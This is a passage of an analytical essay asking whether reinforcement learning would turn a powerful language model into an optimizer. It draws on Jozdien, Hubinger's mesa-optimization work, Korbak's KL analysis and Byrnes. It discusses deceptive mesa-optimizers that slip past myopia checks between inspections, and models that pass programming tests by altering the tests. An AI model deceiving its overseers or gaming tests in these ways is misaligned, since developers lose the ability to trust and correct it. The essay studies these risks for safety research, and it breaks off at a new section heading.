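# Would reinforcement learning turn a powerful language model directly into an optimizer?

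## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to predict text, mostly from the internet, and later train it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or finish a task. For the later training they often use reinforcement learning (RL), which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score, called the reward. People who work on AI safety disagree about what RL does to such a model. The result may still be a predictor of text, with some kinds of text more likely than before, or it may be an optimizer, a system that steers towards outcomes that rank high on some objective. A powerful optimizer could do great harm if its objective differed from what its developers intended.

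In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (July 2022), Arun Jose, who writes as Jozdien, suggested that generative models might be so close to optimizers in model space that applying reinforcement learning to a strong enough language model "would directly get you an optimizer". A generative model reproduces the distribution of its training data. Model space is the set of all possible settings of a network's weights, where each setting is one model.

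The sentence was an aside in a post that Jozdien wrote in a training programme for safety researchers, with Evan Hubinger as his mentor. The post was about a plan, which he credited to a writer called Janus, to use pure predictors to do research on AI safety. Given the right opening text, a strong enough predictor might continue it as a brilliant safety researcher would, and nobody would have to build a system with goals of its own. The plan looks best if language models stay well ahead of agents trained with RL. Jozdien thought that unlikely, partly because so much work on RL was under way and partly because he doubted that research on RL and research on language models could be kept apart. Decision transformers, which recast RL as a prediction problem, already belonged to both fields. If generative models and optimizers were also close together, a few steps of ordinary RL might turn a generative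 model into an optimizer.

He wrote of the idea, "I don't think that's necessarily true", and added that he had no strong opinion on it and that it mattered as one example of a class of dangers. The claim is about "sufficiently powerful" models, so failing to get an optimizer out of a weak one does not count against it. Before any evidence can bear on the claim, we need to define what counts as an optimizer, how direct the change must be, and in what sense two models are close.

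### Prediction and reward

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During pretraining the developers compare those probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjust the weights (the billions of numbers that fix what the network computes) to reduce the loss

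−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

a sum over all positions t in the training text. If the network gave the true next token a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is −ln 0.25, about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.11. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, and nothing in it depends on what would happen if somebody read the network's output and acted on it. The product of this stage, before any further training, is a base model.

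In RL the text to be matched drops out. The model writes, something scores what it wrote, and the developers adjust the weights to raise the expected score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

J(θ) = E[r(x)], with x drawn from π_θ,

where θ stands for the weights, r(x) is the reward for the text x, and π_θ is the policy. A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions, or in this case over tokens. The network can be the same one as before. Korbak and colleagues put the difference in terms of what each kind of thing is for: a generative model should capture a diverse distribution of samples, while a policy should choose the best action.

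The reward can come from several sources. When Jozdien wrote, the popular method was RL from human feedback, in which a second network learns to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. Developers have since added outcome-based RL, which rewards only the final result, such as a passed test. The claim seems to fit outcome-based RL more naturally, since the model can be rewarded for any method that produces the result.

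Jozdien argued that this matters for safety because conditions applied to a generative model "sort outcomes based on likelihood, not optimality". Conditioning a model means restricting or reweighting its distribution by some fact or criterion, for instance through a prompt. If someone asks a predictor for a lot of paperclips, he wrote, it describes a person going to a shop to buy them. Hardly any text about people who need paperclips continues with a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips, so the predictor does not describe one.

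Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose a base model allows three continuations of a story about a man who needs paperclips.

| What the man does | Paperclips he gets | Base model | Base model, given at least 100,000 clips | Policy that maximizes the expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a box at a shop | 1,000 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Orders from a wholesaler | 100,000 | 9.99% | 99.9% | 0% |
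| Seizes the world's steel mills | 1 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |

Under a demanding condition, the predictor still gives most of its probability to the ordinary way of meeting it, and the steel mills remain rare. The maximizing policy gives no weight to how ordinary a continuation is. But this difference depends on the condition. If the requirement rises to a billion clips, the conditioned predictor also gives the steel mills 100 per cent, since no other continuation in the table qualifies. How extreme a predictor's output is depends on the likeliest way of meeting the condition its users set, and much of the later disagreement about RL is over whether a high reward is more like the milder condition or the extreme one.

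### What counts as an optimizer

People use "optimizer" in a behavioural, a mechanistic and a formal sense, and a model can be an optimizer in one sense without being one in the others.

One way to define an optimizer is by its behaviour. In Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization*, an optimizing system moves from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. His smallest example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from an estimate of 1.0 and repeatedly moving it downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps bring it back. This works only within a limited range, although Flint says any starting number will do. From a negative estimate near zero, the same code settles on −√2. A crew building a house is also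 an optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall at night, the crew puts up another in the morning. Moving billiard balls are not, because one small push changes where they all come to rest.

By this definition, even a ball rolling into a valley is an optimizing system, but a weak one, because a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. Behavioural optimization therefore comes in degrees, and a system has more of it if it can overcome a wider range of obstacles. Flint also applies the term to a whole arrangement, such as the crew and the bricks together, but not to a network that only identifies faces. A language model that acts through tools, observes the results and acts again may qualify even if the same model answering a single question does not. One could test this by giving the model a task,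 breaking something halfway through, and checking whether it still completes the task.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. Behaviour cannot settle whether a system is doing this. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running any search, although the person who designed it did run one. Planning programs are optimizers under this definition, and so are learning algorithms, which search through settings of the weights.

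A learning algorithm may find a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process that produces it the base optimizer. In RL, the base optimizer's objective is generally the expected reward. The mesa-optimizer's objective is the criterion its search uses to score options, which no programmer specified. They give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors and trained in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to search for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it would then competently navigate to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a link between search and coherent goals, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the dangerous kind of behaviour.

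In the formal sense, an optimizer is the policy that maximizes a given reward. Korbak and colleagues worked out this policy for a language model whose reward depends only on the text. If one text x* earns the highest reward, the best policy puts all its probability on x*, and if several texts tie, it puts probability only on those. Better exploration or a more faithful reward would not prevent this, because any probability on a lower-scoring text lowers the expected reward. They call the result distribution collapse and point to milder cases in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, where training for reward made a model's text less fluent and less varied.

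A network that always prints x* is thus a perfect optimizer in the formal sense, even though it doesn't search for anything and would keep printing x* if the world changed and made x* useless. The agent in the blue-door maze is the opposite case, since it searches internally and its behavior is persistent, but it earns a poor reward. If "optimizer" has only its formal meaning, the claim that RL produces optimizers means little more than that RL sometimes succeeds. In the other two senses, it is a factual claim. Those senses matter for Jozdien's post because Jozdien fears a mesa-optimizer that behaves like a generative model only because doing so serves its own objective.

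"Directly" is also imprecise. It could mean that RL is enough by itself, without an added planning program or a new architecture. It could mean that a short training run is enough. Or it could mean that the change is abrupt, so that nobody inspecting the model during training would find it partly changed. RL might well produce an optimizer by itself but need an enormous amount of computing and change the model gradually. Jozdien did not say which meaning he intended. The abrupt reading has the most alarming consequences, and a developer who checks a model only before and after training cannot tell whether the change was abrupt.

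### What counts as close

Taken literally, closeness in model space is closeness in weights: subtract one model's weights from the other's and measure the size of the difference. But a user never meets the weights, and two models can also be close in what they output. The usual measure of that is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which for distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

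in units called nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it depends on which of the two comes first. In the paperclip table, the model conditioned on 100,000 clips is 2.3 nats from the base model, because the condition keeps a tenth of the probability and ln 10 is 2.3. The maximizing policy is 9.2 nats away, or ln 10,000. Measured from the base model to the maximizing policy the divergence is infinite, since the policy gives no probability at all to things the base model does nearly all the time.

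Two models can also be close in the sense that a given method needs few steps, samples or hours of computing to turn one into the other. This sense is nearest to the worry in Jozdien's sentence, although he writes about model space.

A small example shows that distance in weights, distance in output and training effort can differ widely. Suppose a network with a billion weights has to choose between answers A and B. It computes a score of 5 for A and 0 for B, multiplies both scores by one last weight w, and picks each answer with a probability proportional to e raised to the result. With w = 1 it answers A 99.3 per cent of the time, and with w = −1 it answers B 99.3 per cent of the time. The two models differ in only one weight, but their outputs are nearly opposite, 4.9 nats apart on a single choice and almost 500 over a hundred independent choices. Now suppose a developer uses RL to make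 the model with w = 1 prefer B. The model tries B about once in 150 attempts, which is often enough for RL to reinforce it. If the score for A were 20 instead of 5, the same change in w would still be enough, but the model would try B only about once in 485 million attempts, and RL can reinforce only what the model tries. Training on written examples of B would avoid this problem because the model wouldn't have to produce B first.

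The distance in weights can also be large when behavior is unchanged. Reordering the units inside a layer, together with their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. A model that searches and a model that has memorized the results of the search can give identical output distributions, and so have a KL divergence of zero, on every question they have been asked, though only the first is an optimizer in the mechanistic sense.

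So we can't tell how easily RL would turn a predictor into an optimizer just from the claim that the two are close in model space. Jozdien came to a similar view in the discussion under his post. He had written that training a language model on its performance over several future tokens would "realistically" produce a mesa-optimizer. A reader objected that this was overconfident because the idea that mesa-optimizers would emerge was still mostly theoretical. Jozdien replied that he had been thinking of later, stronger models, and that he was now less confident because it was unclear how far apart optimizers and generative models are.

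### If the claim is true

The consequence Jozdien spelled out most fully concerns what he called a buffer zone. If developers cannot reliably recognize a deceptive model, because it would hide what it was doing, they might check for some simpler inner property that rules deception out, and step in as soon as the model loses it. One candidate is myopia, which means that a model is concerned only with the next token and not with later effects. The scheme works only if a model that has just lost its myopia remains harmless for a while. The buffer zone is the region of model space, between harmless predictors and dangerous optimizers, where models are no longer myopic but are still harmless. Jozdien thought that such models could exist in principle. For example, a model might predict several tokens at once by a very compute-intensive version of ordinary prediction, and be neither myopic nor an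 optimizer. But if optimizers lie close to generative models, the zone is very small or missing, and training could cross it between two inspections.

He saw a second way for the zone to fail, however far a predictor is from an optimizer. Early in training, a run of text might favour a small optimizer whose objective is to output the word "bananas" as often as possible. It passes the check as long as it stays myopic and predicts well. Once it stops being myopic, it can immediately use deception as a strategy, because pretraining has already made it an optimizer.

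The claim, if true, would also leave less time for the plan to use pure predictors for safety research. Jozdien believed that language models have a strong bias against anything like agency. But if it is "pretty easy to make one an optimizer if you push it hard enough", with RL for example, then a predictor good enough to help with safety research is also a good starting point for anyone who wants an optimizer, and the strongest systems may not remain predictors for long. His main worry about the plan was getting it to work before RL produced artificial general intelligence. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) later developed the plan at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, starting from the assumption that large language models can be understood as predictive models of the world. In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, a later part of the same work, they considered how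 likely that assumption was to be true.

Jozdien's proposed safeguard of starting a large model's training from the weights of a smaller one would also lose much of its value. Models the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were presumably not deceptive optimizers, and a large model grown from a small safe one should stay fairly near it in model space. He noted that models of different sizes may work by different internal mechanisms, in which case the inherited weights would hold the larger model back. He also doubted that controlling the starting point would help much if training tends to end in the same place wherever it begins. The claim about closeness raises a more basic problem, because staying near a safe model is reassuring only if the dangerous ones are far away.

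Jozdien had no good argument that optimizers are far from generative models, or that they are close. He wrote that, at first glance, training on prediction seems like it should yield a generative model, with optimizers a long way off, but that "those aren't strong arguments" and he would have liked better ones. He was discussing pretraining, but RL starts from wherever pretraining ends, so the same gap in the argument carries over. He asked what we would expect to see if the distance were large: "Would we see models intermediate between optimizers and generative models", and what would they be like? In 2022 he had no examples. In the behavioural sense, an intermediate model might be one that pursues an outcome past some obstacles and gives up at others. In the mechanistic sense, it might be one that searches a few steps ahead in one kind of problem and relies on learned responses everywhere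 else. Finding such models would be evidence against an abrupt change from generative model to optimizer, but not against an easy one.

### Where the positions part

Some people expect RL to yield an optimizer because they think a strong base model already contains most of what steering requires, so rewarding results only has to turn it towards an objective. Others expect a conditioned predictor because they think RL only reweights the base model's distribution towards high-scoring text, at least when training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. A third group thinks optimizers are hard to reach. They agree with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, that language models before RL are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers", and that training has to instill the steady pursuit of one objective and may well fail to.

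Four questions divide them:

1. How far does training move the model? A long journey in weights or in output would tell against the claim that the two kinds of model are neighbours. A short one is what believers in the optimizer and believers in the conditioned predictor both expect, so it cannot decide between them.
2. Does RL add abilities, or bring out those that the base model had? A conditioned predictor can produce only what its base model already gave some probability. An optimizer could be made from old abilities or new ones, but it would arrive sooner if the old ones were enough.
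3. Do trained models search for plans internally? This is the mechanistic sense put to the test, and here a base model matters as much as a model after RL, since a search that was present before RL began is not something RL created.
4. Do models trained with RL pursue outcomes more than others do? If they do, they should keep to an objective across repeated attempts and work around obstacles that stop a base model, and their failures should look like consistent pursuit of the wrong thing. If optimizers are hard to reach, the failures should scatter.

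## The case that reinforcement learning would yield an optimizer

Jozdien raised the possibility without arguing for it. He would be right if a strong predictor already contains nearly everything an optimizer needs, because a little RL would then turn it into one. A defender could also say that it hardly matters how close the predictor is to being an optimizer, because RL that rewards results for long enough will build an optimizer from almost any starting point. This second argument doesn't show that predictors are close to being optimizers, but if it is right, most of what people fear from that closeness would happen anyway.

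### What predicting people requires

Most writers have an aim. Someone arguing with an insurer or repairing a program, for example, picks words or steps that serve the aim and changes course when something goes wrong. A predictor of such text does better if it can represent the aim. Suppose the text is the log of a delivery driver who repeatedly reaches junctions with four exits. Without information about the destination, a predictor would assign each exit a probability of 25 per cent. A predictor that infers the destination from earlier turns, and has something like a map, might assign the right exit 90 per cent. Its loss would be far lower, so pretraining pushes the weights towards this kind of predictor.

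Training a model to predict a large part of the internet should produce rough versions of the parts engineers use to build planning programs. The model needs a world model, because text records what happened after people did things. It needs some way of evaluating results, because text is full of judgments, such as a commentator calling a chess move a blunder, a customer complaining, or a test failing. Its ordinary output, a distribution over what a person might do next, can serve as a source of proposed actions. Anyone with access to a base model can combine these parts by hand. They can sample twenty proposals, have the model predict what would follow from each and rate the results for some purpose, and then carry out the best. This procedure searches for options that score high on an objective, and it uses no RL. RL would only have to train the model to combine the parts internally.

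The claim that prediction requires all this is easier to defend for a perfect predictor than for a real one. A real network lowers its loss by learning whatever regularities are easiest to learn, and most tokens depend on grammar, topic and habit. The driver may take the same road every morning out of habit. Text also records the plans people chose far more often than how they found them, so a network can learn which plan goes with which situation without learning how to make one. Such memory fails in situations nobody has written about, so Jozdien had good reason to restrict his claim to sufficiently powerful models. The errors that remain in those models should mostly occur where habit isn't enough to predict the text.

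In general, pretraining also pushes modelled planning towards the human level and no further, because the loss does not reward a predictor for planning better than the writer did. Predicting a text can sometimes be harder than writing it, however. Someone who starts with the prime factors can easily write a page that gives a large number followed by those factors, but a predictor has to factor the number.

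A model can also have the parts without their being connected. In the arrangement above, a person outside the model connected them. A network could use its map only to answer questions about geography and its verdicts only to write reviews, with nothing inside it that makes an action less likely when the predicted result is bad. RL would have to create that link. Written reasoning makes this easier, because a model that writes out its thoughts can propose a step, write down what would follow, judge it and go back, reading its own text at each stage.

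Steven Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, takes something close to this view as his default. Byrnes works on the safety of a future kind of AI that would learn as brains do, and he is sceptical about how much RL has added to language models so far. He thinks a model learns from human text how to press on, backtrack, re-examine an assumption or switch strategy, and RL refines its rules of thumb for when to do each. He thinks this refinement makes a huge difference in practice. If he is right, RL is already joining parts that pretraining supplied.

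### From modelling an optimizer to being one

The argument's next step looks like its weakest, because a model of an optimizer doesn't seem to be an optimizer itself. A biographer can work out where Napoleon would have sent his cavalry without wanting to conquer anything. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, June 2025) gives the example of someone who watches a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. The observer learns that standing in the queue is possible and leads to ice cream, but that knowledge gives them no reason to join unless they already like ice cream or have a human urge to fit in.

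But Byrnes thinks language models differ from the observer on this point. During pretraining, the observation that the next letter is "a" turns into a tendency to output "a" in the same context, without requiring a desire to do so. He calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A human who predicts what somebody will say must still send separate commands to the mouth to say it, whereas a language model's prediction is already its output. In a comment on his 2026 post, he describes a base model that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. The text describes a person with a goal, but if the model has tools, the same continuation can become an action that gets the coat.

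The comparison with the storm fails for the same reason. Modelling a storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a model of a swindler can produce a real letter that could be used to defraud whoever receives it. As far as behaviour is concerned, then, modelling an optimizer amounts to being one, although the output serves a goal only while the text is about someone who has that goal. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a system that represents the objective of its own search. It is unclear whether an objective that the model infers from a document, and drops at the end of it, should count.

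Janus, whose work Jozdien was building on, drew a relevant distinction between a simulator and its simulacra. The simulator is the trained network, seen as a rule that takes any text and gives a probability distribution over how it continues. The simulacra are the characters and processes that appear when someone applies the rule repeatedly. Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which are the same for a rock and a general and do not favour the general's side. Similarly, a language model can continue the general's speech and then his enemy's, or describe lightning killing them both if the story is heading that way. Its simulacra can pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to the network's limits.

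People who expect a conditioned predictor can argue that RL changes which characters appear, and how often, while the network remains a rule for continuing text. Those who expect an optimizer can reply that the network already produces competent goal-seeking characters, so RL only has to make the same one appear for every prompt. Once one character with one objective answers every prompt, it matters little to the people dealing with the system whether the optimizer is the network or the character.

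The analogy with physics also gets weaker once RL begins, because RL adjusts the network according to the outcomes of its outputs, while the laws of physics don't change in response to outcomes. In pretraining, the network's outputs have no effect on the text it sees next, because people had already written that text. In RL, the model reads its own earlier tokens, and its reward depends on what they led to. Training therefore favours early tokens that set up a later success, which prediction on existing text never did.

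Some worries about simulacra don't depend on RL. Jozdien considered a simulated agent with preferences about the world outside the simulation. It might shape the model's output so that further training moved the model in a direction the agent preferred. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reject most stories of this kind. They argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which rely on some subroutine inside the imitator. Even if they are right, their conclusion covers systems that imitate, and would not extend to one that a developer then trained for reward.

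### Asking a predictor for a high score

The decision transformer is the clearest case of a predictor that acts like an optimizer, and Jozdien called it an "initial foray" into turning predictors into optimizers. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* explains it with the Atari game Breakout. The developers write records of people's games as sequences of tokens for the screen state, the action and the reward, and train a network to predict the sequences as they would text. By default, the network plays like a typical human. To get better play, they put a high score in the prompt, and the network predicts what a player who will get that score would do. In the usual version, the prompt gives the reward still to come, called the return-to-go, at every step.

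*Just Ask for Generalization* (Jang, 2021) recommends this as a general recipe: train on both good and bad behaviour, then "just ask nicely" for the best. Jang's reason was that RL absorbs data slowly. Measuring a robot's success rate on a single task to within a couple of per cent can take thousands of trials, and RL needs such estimates repeatedly as the policy changes. Jang also cites a finding by the team behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, that a model trained on players of every level and then conditioned on high skill did better than one that imitated only expert openings.

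An invented game with a single move shows how the change happens. In 600 of 1,000 recorded games, the player rests, which always earns 2 points. In 300, the player makes a safe move, which always earns 6. In the last 100, the player gambles, which earned 10 points ten times and nothing the other ninety times. A perfect predictor of these records behaves as follows.

| Score in the prompt | Rests | Plays safe | Gambles | Average score it then earns |
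|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

With a 6 in the prompt and its weights unchanged, the predictor makes the best move in the game every time. In a longer game it could also recover from interference, because at each step it predicts what a player who will still score well would do from the current state. That makes it an optimizing system in Flint's behavioural sense, for the disturbances that the records cover or the network generalizes to. It may do this without any internal search.

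The last row is where the method goes wrong. A predictor with a score R in its prompt chooses an action a with probability

P(a | R) ∝ P(a) · P(R | a),

whereas an optimizer chooses the action with the highest average R. Every game that reached 10 points was a gamble that came off, so the predictor gambles, and it earns less than it did with no score in the prompt at all. It has mistaken luck for skill. The cure in this toy case is to label each record with the average score of the move the player made, which makes 6 the highest label. In real data those averages are hard to come by, though a player's skill rating, as in AlphaStar, goes some way towards them.

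A request for 20 points fails differently because no record has that score. The formula gives zero divided by zero, so the network's behavior depends on how it extrapolates. Extrapolation sometimes works. Jang describes a method called D-REX, which adds noise to a mediocre player's actions, on the assumption that noise makes play worse, and trains a second network to rank the results. The ranking also holds for play better than any it was trained on, so a policy trained with it can surpass the original player. But a decision transformer prompted with an impossible score isn't guaranteed to extrapolate successfully.

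How much a predictor resembles an optimizer also depends on how its users ask. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* compares three ways: naming a score they would be happy with, naming a high percentile of the recorded scores, or weighting each record by e raised to its score. The author prefers the percentile and is nervous about the exponential weighting, which lets a very high reward outweigh the rarity of the behavior that earned it. The exponential weighting is also closely connected to RL with a KL penalty. In the toy game, the 95th percentile is 6 points, so the predictor plays safe. With the exponential weighting, it gambles 64 per cent of the time and averages about 2.8 points. The exponential weighting is the most aggressive of the three methods and gives the worst result here, because it partly amplifies luck.

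All of these methods stay close to the best play in the records. The online decision transformer can exceed it by playing games itself and adding them to its training data. If its users raise the requested score as the results improve, it imitates its own best games, then the best of those that follow, and so on. The weights now change, but only through training on prediction. The author expects this to be gentler than ordinary RL, because the model would at first give a low probability to a new strategy, such as a deceptive one that scores well. The strategy might take many rounds to become common, which would give people time to notice and discourage it. But the author also allows that the probabilities involved may differ little between bad and good behaviour, in which case bad behaviour could appear suddenly. The author guesses that the more obvious plan, applying ordinary RL to the trained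 predictor, "would probably ruin" the safety advantages.

The decision transformer supports Jozdien's claim by showing that predictors and optimizers can be similar, since in the toy game they differ only by a single number in the prompt. RL on a language model might only make it behave as if the prompt always requested a high score. The analogy is weaker for ordinary text because the developers of a decision transformer attach a score to every record, while ordinary text has only scattered and unreliable signs of success, such as a star rating or the word "solved" at the end of a forum thread. A base model may therefore have learned much less precisely what a high score would look like, which would leave more for it to learn during RL.

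### A search with a replaceable target

If a strong model does plan internally, how much RL would have to change in the model depends on how the planning is organized. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has proposed that capable trained systems may contain a general-purpose search, a procedure that takes a description of a goal and returns a plan, applying itself again to the subgoals. People seem to have something similar, since someone who can plan a surprise party can also plan a burglary. Wentworth drew the hopeful conclusion that researchers with good enough tools for reading a network could find where it holds the goal and write in a better one.

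RL could act on the same place in the network, which in a predictor would hold whatever goal the text implies the speaker has. If training put the same goal there every time, the network would become a mesa-optimizer with nearly all of its weights unchanged, as in the earlier example where a single weight reversed every answer. All of the model's planning skill would carry over at once. A developer might see no partly changed models along the way, because little would need to change. But RL would find the new goal quickly only if the model already pursued it sometimes.

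*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* considers a network that reproduces human behaviour by planning three actions ahead in a human-like model of the world. Changing three to four would be a tiny adjustment, but it would move the behaviour in a direction that people might not foresee. The paper argues that if planning three actions ahead imitates people well, planning four should not look very strange. That is reasonable for one extra action, but RL would keep favouring longer plans as long as each added action raised the reward.

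Critics of the idea point to how much computation search takes. A network that performs 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so the quality of the result depends mostly on which plans it considers. Good candidates come from experience, and much experience is useful for only one goal. If someone changed a chess engine's goal from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but its method of evaluating positions and its tables of solved endings would be nearly worthless. Wentworth's side can answer that plenty of knowledge is useful for almost any goal, such as knowing how to raise money or persuade people. A model trained on the projects of millions of writers should have far more of this knowledge than a chess engine, so the chess analogy probably overstates the difficulty. But the knowledge helps only if the search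 exists, which experiments on the insides of networks would have to establish.

### Enough training on outcomes

The other defence does not depend on any of this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that an AI could not run a company for years or invent a new field of science by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the actions that work. He thinks that in practice the AI must either be imitating skilled people or have what he calls consequentialism, meaning that it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. RL and planning algorithms are designed to produce consequentialism, and they raise the score by any means available. In his example, a rule that it is bad to lie becomes a rule that it is bad to get caught lying.

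Outcome-based RL makes a model less likely to act on habits that reduce reward, such as scruples or a human readiness to give up, and more likely to work around obstacles. If training goes on long enough, starting from a good predictor rather than random weights should make little difference except to how long it takes.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, started without any human games. Byrnes points out that in 72-hour training runs it surpassed what chess and Go players had worked out over centuries. This is strong evidence that RL can create abilities a system did not start with. It is weaker evidence that RL creates a searcher, because AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search procedure and gave it the rules of the game. Board games also have a clear winner and are very easy to repeat, unlike most other things people want done.

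Byrnes thinks that today's RL mainly makes language models favour some behaviours from pretraining over others. *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model produces a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after RL from human or AI feedback, and 30 per cent after outcome-based RL. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributes about 156 bits and all of the RL about 8. In his 2026 post, he roughly estimates that RL might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information even if it took half of the training compute. He also notes that models still reason in mostly readable language, although RL usually doesn't reward them for it.

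A reader of the post objected that bits are a poor measure of importance. The reader argued that pretraining teaches a model many facts, such as details about pastry shops, while RL may change little except its goals and general way of reasoning, which are what matter for safety. Byrnes largely agreed, adding that pretraining also shapes goals. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to the claim that a predictor is close to being an optimizer. If a predictor already has most of what steering requires, the change that makes it an optimizer should be small in bits.

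Byrnes expects one of two outcomes. In the first, which he considers more likely, language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation. He thinks they would then never get far beyond what people have written, and superintelligence would come from some other kind of AI. In the second, somebody finds a way to take language models far beyond what people have written, and the only way he sees is to give them the full power of consequentialism. So he doesn't support Jozdien's claim about current language models, but he expects an optimizer in either case.

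Byrnes defends the either/or with a thought experiment in the discussion under the same post. Millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world. If they developed new sciences and industries, as humans would, there must have been some mechanism for selecting which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that it would have to select ideas by their consequences, or errors would pile up, and that over the centuries its influence would replace that of pretraining. A commenter replied that humans also select by consequences but are mostly not ruthless, because they have social instincts, and that a model might pick up something equivalent by imitating them. This reply doesn't undermine the claim that the models would become optimizers, but it makes it less certain what they would optimize for.

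Byrnes expects the share of behaviour that is reliably nice to shrink gradually between today's models and those in the box. In *Foom & Doom 2* he divides a pretrained model's behaviour into a large share that is nice and stays nice, a small share that is nice until betrayal is advantageous, and a remainder that is incoherent or bad-tempered. RL from human feedback removes most of the remainder but cannot distinguish between the two kinds of niceness. Outcome-based RL then selects for success by any means, so the treacherous share grows and the others shrink. Better tests and supervision might slow this down, but he does not know whether they could stop it.

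In 2026 he wrote that models were "definitely not 100% ruthless sociopaths all the time", but were somewhat like that sometimes, and he found it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RL had been enough to cause this. His observation is some of the best support for the argument from closeness, though he made it for another purpose. If RL supplies only a small part of a model's abilities and already produces a recognizable drive for the score, then a predictor may be close to becoming an optimizer. But human text also contains many people who cheat on tests and cut corners to meet a target, and a predictor that RL has merely tilted towards high-scoring text would imitate them more often too.

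## The case that the trained model remains a conditioned predictor

Tilting a predictor towards high-scoring text has an exact mathematical form, at least on paper. Korbak and colleagues worked it out for RL with a KL penalty, and people who expect RL to leave a predictor behind usually start from their result. The penalty changes the objective of RL to

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the base model, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the base model.

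Finding the best policy takes only a few lines. Both terms are averages over the texts the policy writes, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) ln [π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))].

This would be a KL divergence if the quantity in the denominator added up to one over all texts. It adds up to some other number, Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

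J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The policy does not affect Z, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

Korbak and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule with the base model as the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well the hypothesis accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. Here the hypotheses are texts, and exp(r(x)/β) is the weight of the evidence that text x is good. Developers can make the match literal by setting β to 1 and the reward to ln q(x), where q(x) is people's estimate of the probability that text x has some property. The formula then multiplies each text's probability by q(x). *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends rewards of this kind because they make it clearer what the model is being conditioned on.

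Suppose a base model is completing a company's reply to a customer whose parcel is lost. It writes a form letter (reward 0) 90 per cent of the time, an apology (reward 1) 9 per cent of the time and a refund offer (reward 3) 1 per cent of the time.

| | Form letter | Apology | Refund | Average reward | Distance from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.12 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 0.63 | 0.33 nats |
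| β = 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 2.28 | 2.8 nats |
| β = 0.25 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 2.99 | 4.6 nats |

At β = 1 the policy is still recognizably the base model, with kinder outputs. At β = 0.25 it is nearly the policy that maximizes the reward, and the formula has no threshold in between at which a conditioned predictor becomes a maximizer. So the result of Korbak and colleagues supports the predictor view only when combined with a claim about how strong the update is, or about what survives a strong update.

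Much of the base model's distribution survives if the reward is pass or fail, as it often is in outcome-based RL. Dymetman (2026) showed in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β, the weight on the KL penalty, shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on passing. The filtered model keeps the relative probabilities of everything that passes, and its KL divergence from the base model is −ln A nats, where A is the base model's pass rate. Suppose a base model passes a programming test 10 per cent of the time, 9.9 by repairing the program and 0.1 by altering the test. The filtered model repairs the program 99 per cent of the time and alters the test 1 per cent, however weak the penalty, and it is 2.3 nats from the base model. If the model cannot repair the program, altering the test is the only way to pass,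 so the filtered model always does it. The same reversal occurred in the paperclip table when the requirement rose to a billion clips.

### Choosing the best of many samples

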